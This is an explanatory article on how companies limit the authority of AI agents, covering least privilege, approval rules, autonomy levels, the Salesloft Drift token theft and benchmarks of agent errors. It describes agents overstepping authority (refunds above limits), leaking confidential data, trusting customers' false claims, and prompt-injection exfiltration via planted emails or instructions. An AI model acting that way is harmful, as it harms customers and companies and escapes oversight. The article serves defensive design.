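# Limits on the autonomy of business AI agents in sales, customer service, coding and healthcare support

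## What a business AI agent is and what it means to limit its authority

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over several steps by calling software tools. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, but an agent can also look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer, so a mistake can affect a bank account or customer record before anyone has reviewed it. Companies now use agents in sales, customer service, software development and healthcare support. In each area, they have to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it should be unable to take.

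Companies have long restricted what employees may sign and what software may access. Both kinds of restriction are harder to apply to AI agents because nobody fixes an agent's steps in advance. As Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in their research survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the user supplies a goal and the agent selects operations as information comes in. Two ways of reaching the same goal may involve opening different records and have different effects, and permission for one does not necessarily cover the other.

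### How an agent carries out a request

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a £180 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, sends it the company's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools, all as text. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a short, structured text request, to look up the customer's order. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result (delivered three days ago, paid by card) to the model's next input. The model then outputs two more tool calls, one to fetch the returns policy and one to refund £180 to the card. Its last output is a reply to the customer with no tool call, so the harness stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome, and treats it as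 what distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow or a single prompt.

Before the payment system executes a tool call, it checks the request's credentials. The request must carry a valid key or token, and the system checks which account the key belongs to and what that account may do. This check doesn't use the company's instructions or the conversation with the customer. If the account may refund any amount, refunds of £180 and £18,000 both go through.

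The credential may belong to the agent's own account, or the agent may work with the same rights as the employee using it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the second arrangement in one of the 20 deployments they studied through interviews. Zhou and Zhang also describe designs in which a separate custodian program holds the credential, so that it never appears in the text the model processes. The custodian compares the requested operation with the one the user approved and executes the request only if they match.

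One authorisation rarely covers a whole job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed and send it to a named recipient. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records, and it discloses them to any outside service it uses to process them. It then shares the draft with a reviewing agent and sends information out of the organisation in the final message. Each step needs its own authorisation, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

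### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

Discussions of agents often confuse several ideas, including capability, permission and authority. The lamp refund shows how these three differ. Capability is what the agent can do competently, and here it can read the policy, see that the order qualifies and correctly calculate the £180 refund. Permission is what the technical system lets it do, and the payment account behind its refund tool accepts refunds of any size. Authority is what the organisation has entitled it to do, and in this shop refunds above £100 are a team leader's responsibility. The agent therefore has the ability and permission to make the refund, but not the authority. If it goes ahead anyway, the payment clears without a warning because the company's rule is written down but not built into the payment system.

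Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person deciding or checking first, and it can vary within the agent's authority. If a £60 refund is under the shop's limit, the shop may still have a clerk confirm each one, or it may let the agent issue them immediately. The opposite mismatch, authority without permission, is mostly a nuisance. If the agent's key has expired, for example, the call fails and an employee finishes the job.

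Papers use these terms differently. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines authority and autonomy into a single "allowed autonomy level", which it distinguishes from capability, just as an employee may be able to do a job unaided but still have to ask first. Zheng and colleagues work at ExxonMobil and describe two systems that the company deliberately allows to do less than they can. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data and can start the jobs that refill them. It could plan and finish the whole repair on its own, but a human supervisor approves consequential steps because a bad refill job can corrupt downstream data systems. The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, where staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well, and engineers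 have no independent record to check the answer against. The paper leaves evaluation of the framework to future work, so the two cases show how a company reasoned but not whether it chose the right settings.

### Low and high stakes in four functions

A sales agent that summarises a client's past orders before a call does little harm if it errs, but if it offers a discount or a delivery date, the company may have to honour it. For customer service, Patel's trade-press editorial *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails* contrasts checking an order's status with cancelling the order, and recommending a refund with releasing the funds. A coding agent is safest when it drafts a change for an engineer to review, and far riskier when it runs a command that deletes data in the production environment, the live systems and data that customers depend on. In healthcare support,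 actions range from booking an appointment to changing a patient's dose.

Many tasks fall in between. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. Although this is paperwork, an error can delay a patient's approval, and the team learns of the error only after it has caused a delay or a financial loss.

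### Where a limit can sit

The shop can keep its agent to refunds of £100 in four ways, which differ in how much they depend on the model's behaviour.

A business can limit an agent's authority by withholding permissions. It can give the agent no refund tool, or set the payment account behind the tool to reject anything above £100. Software enforces this limit fully, so it holds even if the model misreads the policy or a customer persuades it to make an exception. Restricting the account is more robust if the agent also has a general tool, such as a web browser, through which it might reach the payment system another way. Withholding permissions follows security engineers' rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed lets its agent for software incidents read the systems and write bug reports for engineers,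 but not modify production.

With prior approval, the agent keeps the tool, but the harness or payment system holds the call until a person agrees. Software enforces the pause and a person supplies the judgement, so the company can be sure only that someone clicked, not that they checked what they were approving. The approval must also stay tied to a specific action. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue.

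After-the-fact review lets the refund go out and has a person check all refunds, or a sample, later. Software can guarantee that refunds are logged and the sample is selected, but the review can't stop a wrong refund from going out. It therefore suits acts that the company can reverse without too much expense or effort. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, and contrast it with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. Some teams combine review with approval. In two of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied, a second model scores the agent's outputs, experts receive the low-scoring ones, and people check a random share of the rest.

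The weakest limit is an instruction. For example, a company writes "do not refund more than £100" into the text that the model receives but does not change the payment account. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) classifies this arrangement as having no known enforcement mechanism, because it relies on the agent's best effort to comply. A model that almost always follows the instruction may still fail through error or through prompt injection, in which the agent treats text planted in material it reads as an instruction. "Ask a team leader before any refund above £100" is also just an instruction if it appears only in the text the model receives and the refund tool works without the team leader, even though it reads like a requirement for prior approval.

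Some companies add a guardrail, a second AI model that checks the first one's proposed actions. Its verdicts are not fully predictable, and attackers can adapt to it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 enforce their rules deterministically, either through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user for approval at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser and for which they found no way to set permissions. These products were made for individual users, and a company that builds its own harness can impose controls that they lack.

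### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have tried to grade autonomy on a scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels, each after the role left to the user.

| Level | Role of the user | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
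| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only to resolve a blocker, supply a credential or sign off a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and switch it off |

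To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with a fixed model, fixed tools and a single research request, would behave at each of the five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, their term for the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised, while one with many tools may consult its user at every step.

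The scale describes a working relationship well but is too coarse for limiting a business agent, because one agent takes many kinds of action. The shop's agent might sensibly check order status at Level 5, issue large refunds at Level 4 and have no means of changing the bank details on an account. A single level for the whole agent would either make a clerk approve every status check or let large refunds through without approval. Level 4 reserves consequential actions for approval, but somebody must decide which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find this hard to determine reliably. They also define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In customer service that is the customer, and the shop does not want customers approving their own refunds.

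*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels and adds a second scale for the reach of the agent's tools, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and on how difficult it is to reverse in practice. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a payment easier to recover. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as separate from permission to take part in an action. Its scale runs from observing, through proposing and acting after approval, to acting alone within set bounds and delegating to other agents. A company can apply such a scale separately to each type of action, which is closer to how it already treats its staff.

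A single product can have more than one level of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with developers. Thirteen of them are platforms for automating business tasks, which the Index places at Levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing its agent and at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running. These levels describe what the products offer, and a customer may configure them to allow less autonomy.

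### How far companies let agents act alone

Official statistics mostly measure the use of AI in general. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, and that only 10% of those used it extensively. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reported that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Sales and marketing was the most common function, and 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks.

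The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. According to its *AI Adoption Research*, 16% used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred. Among all AI users, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of the AI's output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported none. The sample excluded the health sector, and the fieldwork is now a year and a half old.

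Finance has moved faster. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of surveyed financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% at a more mature stage. In the same report, 55% of the firms ranked loss of human oversight among the top risks. The adoption figures do not measure how much an agent does before a person steps in.

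Pan and colleagues come closest to measuring that, in a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served the company's own employees, where errors do less harm and expert help is close by. The number of steps is an imperfect measure, since a single step that issues a refund has more effect than fifty lookups. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events. They answered between July and October 2025, so agents built on newer models may well run longer before anyone intervenes.

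## Read access to customer data in sales

Companies new to agents are often advised to start with read-only access and add write access later. This helps with one class of harm, since a read-only agent can't delete an account or overwrite a phone number, and if it misunderstands its task, somebody can run it again. Sales seems well suited to this approach because much of the work before a client meeting is reading. An agent might go through the client's record in the customer database, the last few months of email and the notes from earlier calls, then write a one-page brief for the salesperson.

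Read-only access stops an agent from changing or deleting the company's records, but it does not limit how many clients' records the agent can open or where its output goes. An agent that can read a record and pass on its contents can therefore breach confidentiality. Such a breach is hard to repair because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access blocks future reads but cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient.

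### Least privilege and the job role

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the rule of least privilege for both people and programs. The rule limits the damage that an accident, error or attack can do. The paper deals with both unauthorised use and unauthorised modification of information, so the rule covers reading as well as writing.

Most companies apply the rule by job role. A new account manager receives the account manager's permissions, which cover whatever the job might require over a year. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) explains this as a compromise, since resetting an employee's access for every task would take up too much of other people's time. This leaves much of that access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa,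 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

An agent that inherits an account manager's role can read every client's contract, even when it has only been asked to prepare for a call with one client. A human account manager mostly leaves the extra access unused, because people read slowly and anyone who opened four hundred contracts in an afternoon would have to explain why. An agent can open that many in minutes, and text from a stranger may influence which ones it opens.

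Limiting an agent to the permissions its plan requires isn't always enough, because the plan itself may be too intrusive. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for producing the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may require all of its permissions, but the report can be produced without that plan. Similarly, an agent preparing a client brief might pull a whole region's call notes to summarise one client's.

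### Permissions computed for each task

An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and set the agent's permissions before work begins. Noyan built and tested a system that does this in three stages. The agent's department first sets a ceiling on its permissions. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules break up dangerous pairs of permissions, for instance by removing external email from an agent that can read the database. The agent starts work with only the credentials that remain after all three stages, so it can't misuse any others.

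The test used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments, 500 for training the model and 100 for testing it. Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by risk and measured how much of the total weight each stage removed from an agent that holds every permission. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9%. Adding the task model raised this to 84.4%, and nearly all of the gain came from the model.

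That figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts permissions that the system should have left in place. In 21% of the test tasks, the model withheld at least one permission the agent needed, so the agent would have had to ask for it or fail. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this rate below 10% and reach a precision of at least 0.90, but no setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given the same job, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. All the tasks were legitimate, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle an attacker who can influence the task description. Noyan expects the model to grant too many permissions in that case.

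Noyan's results also suggest that read access should not be treated as harmless. Noyan places database reading in the highest risk tier, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining risk-weighted excess. Noyan attributes the problem to the permission itself, because "read the database" covers both looking up a phone number and opening every contract, and a model cannot grant only part of it. Noyan proposes splitting the permission by the sensitivity of the data.

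The rule against combining database access with external email exempts the fictional company's customer success department, which sends renewal proposals to customers. That work routinely involves both reading private records and writing to outsiders, so a blanket ban on combining them would stop it.

### Elastic privilege

Fixed access rights also fail when an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another file. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic privilege, in which access expands on request and then shrinks back automatically. They illustrate the design with a simulation, but nobody has yet shown that it works in practice.

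Under this scheme, a sales agent would have a small baseline of access, perhaps one client's contact details and incoming messages. Its owner would also set an envelope, the most it can ever request, such as the contracts and call notes of one salesperson's clients. The agent gets any access above the baseline through a temporary lease. In the paper's example settings, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and every minute uses up part of a 600-unit budget that refills at five units a minute. When the lease ends or the budget runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws the extra access, regardless of what the model does.

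The price per minute is a weight for the type of access (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration) times a multiplier that grows as the agent nears a forbidden combination of properties. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. If the combination has three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The agent cannot buy the third property, and this absolute limit is the ceiling. Repeated requests raise the price further.

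An agent that has read emails from outsiders and then opens one client's contract has two of the three properties and uses three units a minute, which the refill replaces. If it opens eight clients' contracts, it uses at least 24 units a minute, and a full budget lasts about half an hour. The model sees these rates and can choose a plan that uses less, although Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether models will respond to the rates.

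In their simulated attack, a planted instruction leads a coding agent to collect private files and try to publish them. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. Only the ceiling prevents publication. The budget reduces how much the agent can see and for how long, but the authors acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds.

By design, the weights rank reading as the least powerful kind of access, because they measure what an agent can change. A separate label on the data accounts for confidentiality. A company that used the weights without the labels would put read access to its contract archive near the bottom of its list of risks.

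### Prompt injection and the three-part combination

A model receives the company's rules, the salesperson's request and an email from a stranger as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which of them has the authority to instruct it. Prompt injection exploits this. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. Later text can also override any security guidance in the agent's instructions.

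Sales agents routinely read outsiders' words in enquiries, email threads and call transcripts. Some of those words end up in the customer database, so a record that looks internal may contain text from an outsider.

An attacker can use a planted instruction to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel to the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a guideline against allowing all three in one session. An agent that reads contracts but no outside text can't receive an attacker's instruction, and one that reads strangers' emails but has no access to private data has nothing to reveal. If an agent has all three, a stranger can email it an instruction to take private records from a database and send them out. Each tool call may be within the agent's permissions,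 so a check on individual calls can miss the theft.

Removing the outgoing channel suits the agent that writes client briefs. Planted text could still distort a brief, for example by making a poor prospect look promising, but the contracts would stay inside the company. The agent must also lose web access, because a request to a website sends information to whoever runs the site. Noyan's rules treat web requests as a possible route out for this reason. A web search tool that looks read-only can therefore restore the outgoing channel.

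An agent that answers enquiries on the company's website can work from the public catalogue alone, without private data. A hostile visitor may then get it to write something foolish, but can't extract a client's contract. Keeping untrusted text away from an agent is harder in sales, because much of the job is reading what clients write. It is feasible for narrow tasks, such as drafting renewal letters from contract dates and product codes that staff have entered.

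A company can also restrict outgoing email without blocking it entirely. If the email tool accepts only the address of the client whose file is open, a planted instruction can't make the agent send that file to a stranger. Noyan estimated that controlling external email with a fixed list of permitted recipients would improve precision and reduce the share of tasks with a missing permission from 21% to 18%.

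Withdrawing access after the agent has read the file doesn't undo the combination, because the text remains in the model's input. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the labels permanent for the session, so an agent that has held private data counts as still holding it until the company discards everything in its context. Zhou and Zhang review more precise systems that attach restrictions to individual pieces of data and check them at each tool call. Such a system could allow a contract term in an internal brief but block it from an external email, if someone has labelled the term correctly.

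### Disclosure without an attacker

Breaking up the combination protects against outsiders who plant instructions. It does less to stop an agent from giving confidential information to someone who simply asks for it, or from including it in a message because it seemed relevant.

Salesforce, which sells customer databases, published an early test of AI agents with read access to customer data. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) used two Salesforce systems filled with synthetic records, 29,101 for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The agents could search the database and reply to the user, but they had no tool for changing records. Most of the 4,280 queries belonged to 19 work tasks, such as drawing insights from sales calls and spotting invalid product configurations in a quote. Another 480 asked for information that the agent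 should refuse to give.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed at most 58% of the tasks at either company when it received the whole request at once, and at most 35% when a simulated user released the details over a conversation. Following a set workflow was easier, with success rates of 83% and 90% at the two companies. Of 20 sampled failures by the same model, nine occurred because it didn't ask for all the information it needed.

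The confidentiality queries were requests for other customers' personal details, internal sales figures or unpublished company rules. Under the standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of them. When Huang and colleagues added explicit guidelines on declining such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate in single exchanges rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its score on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini had the highest refusal rate with the guidelines, 62.9%, which dropped to 47.9% in longer conversations. These read-only agents disclosed one customer's details to another because their database access covered both. Limiting each search to the customer in the conversation would have kept other customers' details out of reach without relying on the model to refuse.

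Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their task scores are now out of date, but the confidentiality problem has persisted. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, gave nine models 125 simulated office tasks in which the agent had to pass on some of what it retrieved and withhold the rest. The share of tasks with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. GPT-5 disclosed something improperly in 28% of tasks overall and in 17% of those with a recipient outside the company. DeepSeek-R1 leaked less often than GPT-5 but conveyed only 53% of the information it was supposed to pass on, against GPT-5's 93%. Models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

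Later models complete more of the work but still disclose too much. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents reveal sensitive conclusions that they piece together from several tools. Six models, including GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 98% of tasks on average but revealed a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't require in 89% of cases. That rate rose from 79% in the simplest group of cases to 93% in the group that combined the most tools. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) includes an example in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra improperly discloses information while sending an update about a job candidate. It also finds that agents protect obvious identifiers, such as card numbers, far better than information whose sensitivity depends on context. Most of a sales database is the second kind, including renewal dates, which look harmless but are sensitive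 if a competitor gets them.

These tests differ too much from *CRMArena-Pro* to show how far models have improved on it, but they do show that a high task score is poor evidence of discretion. They mostly judge what the agent discloses, whereas *PrivacyPeek* (2026) examines what it retrieves, counting fields and time periods that the task didn't require. A company can run the same check on its own access logs before any of the unneeded data reaches an outsider.

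### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used a sales chatbot's access to copy customer data from a large number of companies. The chatbot, Drift, is an AI agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites, and many had connected it to their Salesforce databases. The attackers stole the tokens Drift used for those connections, which let them query the databases directly without misleading the chatbot or relying on a model error.

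The attack ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. They also used tokens for a separate email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

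Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The company had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the stolen credential let the attacker list every type of object in its Salesforce system. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. At the security company Zscaler, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), the exposed data included contact details, licensing and commercial information, and the text of support cases.

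The attackers got all of this by reading, so a read-only connection would not have protected it, but narrower read access would have. A chatbot that passes on visitors' enquiries has little reason to read old support cases, and without that permission its token would not have let the attackers read any of them. If the chatbot did need to look up a visitor's own case, limiting it to one record at a time and blocking bulk exports would have made copying the archive far slower and easier to notice.

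Restricting where a token works would have helped as well. *The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity company Okta, describes how attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that other programs cannot use a stolen copy. Short token lifetimes alone would have added little, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens as the old ones expire.

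Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the attacker finished copying Cloudflare's data. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October, attackers stole tokens in the same way from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce.

### A rival client's terms

Suppose a paper cup supplier sells to two competing coffee chains. A salesperson asks an agent to prepare a pitch to the first chain, which is considering a larger order. Using the salesperson's access, the agent looks for a comparable deal and opens the second chain's contract, which gives an 18% discount for a three-year commitment. The draft pitch proposes a 17% discount for three years and doesn't mention the second chain. The agent hasn't changed any records or sent any messages, and no attacker was involved.

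This does not break a rule about write access, but it is a problem under the theory of contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to receive. The second chain agreed its terms with the supplier so that the two could do business, not to help the supplier negotiate with a competitor, and the contract may well forbid that use.

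A salesperson who handles two competing clients knows both sets of terms, and some companies assign such clients to different people for this reason. A person can't forget one client before meeting another, but an agent can start each task without the other client's file. Because this separation is much easier with software, what companies tolerate in people is a poor guide to what they should allow an agent.

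Telling the agent to ignore the rival's terms is less reliable than withholding them. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write stories. For four of the five main models, a guesser choosing between two options identified the secret 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fifth, GPT-5.4, did not leak in this way. When most models were told to actively hide the word, the guesser's score fell well below 50%, which suggests that they were avoiding it, and a noticeable omission can also be a clue. A sales pitch is very different from a story, but a rival's price can influence the pitch more directly because it is useful for the task.

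A salesperson checking the draft won't reliably catch the problem either, because nothing in it shows where the proposed 17% discount came from. The supplier may still learn from its contracts as a whole. Its pricing team can work out an acceptable discount range from many clients' contracts and give it to the sales staff, as long as no single client's terms can be inferred from it. The agent then receives the range without opening the contracts.

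A sales agent can read records without asking if they belong to the client it is working on, or if the company would show them to any client. The database should enforce that boundary for each task and refuse requests for another client's terms, even if the salesperson who assigned the work could open them. The agent should start work for the next client in a new session with nothing carried over, and it should have no bulk export tool. An agent that has read both private records and outsiders' messages can draft a reply, but it should not be able to send anything to an address outside that client's account. Whether it may send the pitch to the client depends on what the pitch commits the company to.

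## Write access in customer service, from refunds to handing over to a person

Most customers who contact a company want it to change something, for example by refunding a purchase, redirecting a parcel or closing an account. An agent with read-only access has to leave these requests to staff. An agent with write access can complete them itself, but the actions have very different consequences, and a company that allows or forbids them all together ignores those differences. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent of a simulated online shop 15 tools. Seven of them change the shop's records, including one that returns an order and another that changes a customer's address.

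### Sorting writes by the harm they can do

The comparison depends on how much an error costs, whether the company can undo the action, who bears the loss and how the error is likely to recur.

| Write | Loss from one error | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the loss | How errors recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a note | Usually a few minutes of work | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | Staff, or a customer the note misdescribes | Often, and a false note can mislead later decisions |
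| Issuing a refund | The amount refunded | Sometimes | The company | Often, and some people will provoke them |
| Changing an address | From one parcel to everything in the account | The record, but not what has gone to the wrong address | Usually the customer first | Rarely by accident, but thieves will try |
| Closing an account | Lost access, lost history and missed payments | Only if the company delays deletion | The customer | Rarely |

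An agent can usually add notes without human approval, but it should attribute a customer's claims to the customer. If a customer says that a manager promised a full refund and the agent records the promise as a fact, the next agent to open the file may treat it as the company's own record. No refund should depend on such a note.

Whether a write is reversible depends partly on how the company designs it. If closing an account deletes it at once, an error is permanent. If the agent can only suspend the account, and the system deletes it 30 days later, the customer has a month to object.

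### Why an address change can be worse than a refund

A $60 refund to the card that paid for the order can cost the company at most $60. Changing a customer's contact details moves no money, but it can let someone impersonate the customer, because companies send replacement cards, password links and security codes to the postal address, email address or phone number on file. A company that ranks actions by the amount they pay out would put these changes near the bottom despite that risk.

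Suppose a thief has a customer's name and date of birth from an old data leak. She tells a bank's AI agent that she has moved house, and the agent updates the address. A week later she asks for a replacement card, which the bank posts to the new address. Each request looks ordinary, and the second matches the bank's records because the agent has already changed the address. The bank can correct the address in seconds once it learns of the theft, but by then she may have emptied the account.

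One product may offer both steps. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* lists things Capital One said its chatbot Eno could do, including updating personal information, replacing a card and adding authorised users. The report describes no theft through Eno, but an agent with those tools could carry out every step in the example.

Requiring a clerk to approve changes to account details helps little if the clerk sees only the name and date of birth that the agent already accepted. It is safer to confirm the change through the old phone number or email address, and to have the system block replacement cards and large payments for some days afterwards. The company might also let the agent redirect a single parcel without approval, since that puts only one parcel at risk, but not change the address on the account.

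### When prior approval pays for itself

A reviewer's time costs money, and most of what an agent proposes will be correct. Reviewing a type of action before it takes effect pays when

d × p × L × (1 − r) > c

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, L is the loss from a wrong one, r is the share of that loss the company can recover, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches and c is the cost of a review. Without a review, the company loses p × L × (1 − r) on an average action. The review prevents a share d of that loss.

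In a hypothetical case, 2% of an agent's refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, money paid in error is never recovered, and each review costs $3. A review then saves an average of 1.6 cents per dollar refunded (0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016), so it breaks even on a refund of about $188 ($3 ÷ 0.016). Reviewing a $50 refund would save 80 cents on average, while reviewing a $1,000 refund would save $16.

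The break-even loss depends heavily on the inputs. It doubles to $375 if the company can recover half of what it wrongly pays out, or if reviewers catch only 40% of errors, which is possible when they approve hundreds of requests a day. If the agent improves and only 0.5% of its refunds are wrong, it rises to $750.

Even if only one address change in a thousand is fraudulent, a review that catches 80% of the fraud on accounts holding $5,000 saves an average of $4 per change, which is more than the review costs. If the clerk has only the information the agent had and catches just 20%, the saving drops to $1, which is less than the review costs. Calling the phone number previously on file may cost more than a glance at the screen, but it is worth more because it catches a larger share of the fraud.

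L should include losses that fall on the customer. A company that counts only its own losses would put the loss from closing the wrong account close to zero, and the rule would recommend no review. Likewise, c should include the time customers spend waiting and the valid requests that reviewers wrongly reject.

### Repeated and provoked errors

The rule relies on averages. A shop that makes 10,000 refunds of $50 a month, with 2% of them wrong, loses $10,000. Reviewing them all would cost $30,000 and prevent only $8,000 of the loss, so the shop is right to issue them without review. But this assumes errors are scattered and the error rate stays at 2%.

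A faulty update to the returns policy can make every refund on one product wrong. Customers can also cause errors deliberately. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents at a simulated bank. In one task, the system showed the agent that a disputed payment was still under review, but the customer then claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes and asked for the money. Many agents applied the credit without checking. Trusting the customer's word in this way accounted for about 4% of the failures they analysed.

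Someone who finds a false claim that gets a refund can repeat it from other accounts, keeping each request below the review threshold. A thousand false claims of $180 would cost the shop $180,000, and none would go to a person for approval. The error rate for those requests is close to 100%, but the shop doesn't know which requests they are.

A cap on total payouts limits this loss. The shop normally refunds about $17,000 a day, so it might set the payment account to stop automatic refunds once they reach $25,000 in a day. The fraud could then cost at most that much before a person investigated. A lower cap for each customer would catch someone who splits a $600 claim into four. This cap works better if it counts refunds by payment card or delivery address, because opening new accounts is easy.

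Once the total reaches the cap, further refunds should go to staff. If the system refused them, a fraudster could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers without refunds. The payment system should enforce the cap, as it does the limit on a single refund, so that a misled agent cannot exceed it. Fraud slow enough to stay under the cap will still get through, so the shop should also check a sample of small refunds afterwards.

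### Measuring how often agents get it right

Applying the approval rule requires an error rate. The best-known public tests of service agents are the τ-bench family, which began at the customer service company Sierra. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal that the agent cannot see. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one outcome that fits both the policy and the customer's wishes. It also checks that the agent's messages included any required facts, such as the amount saved.

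This check allows for different conversations that reach the same result. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent with seven successes in eight trials scores 87.5% for one attempt, but only 35 of the 70 possible groups of four trials contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 50%.

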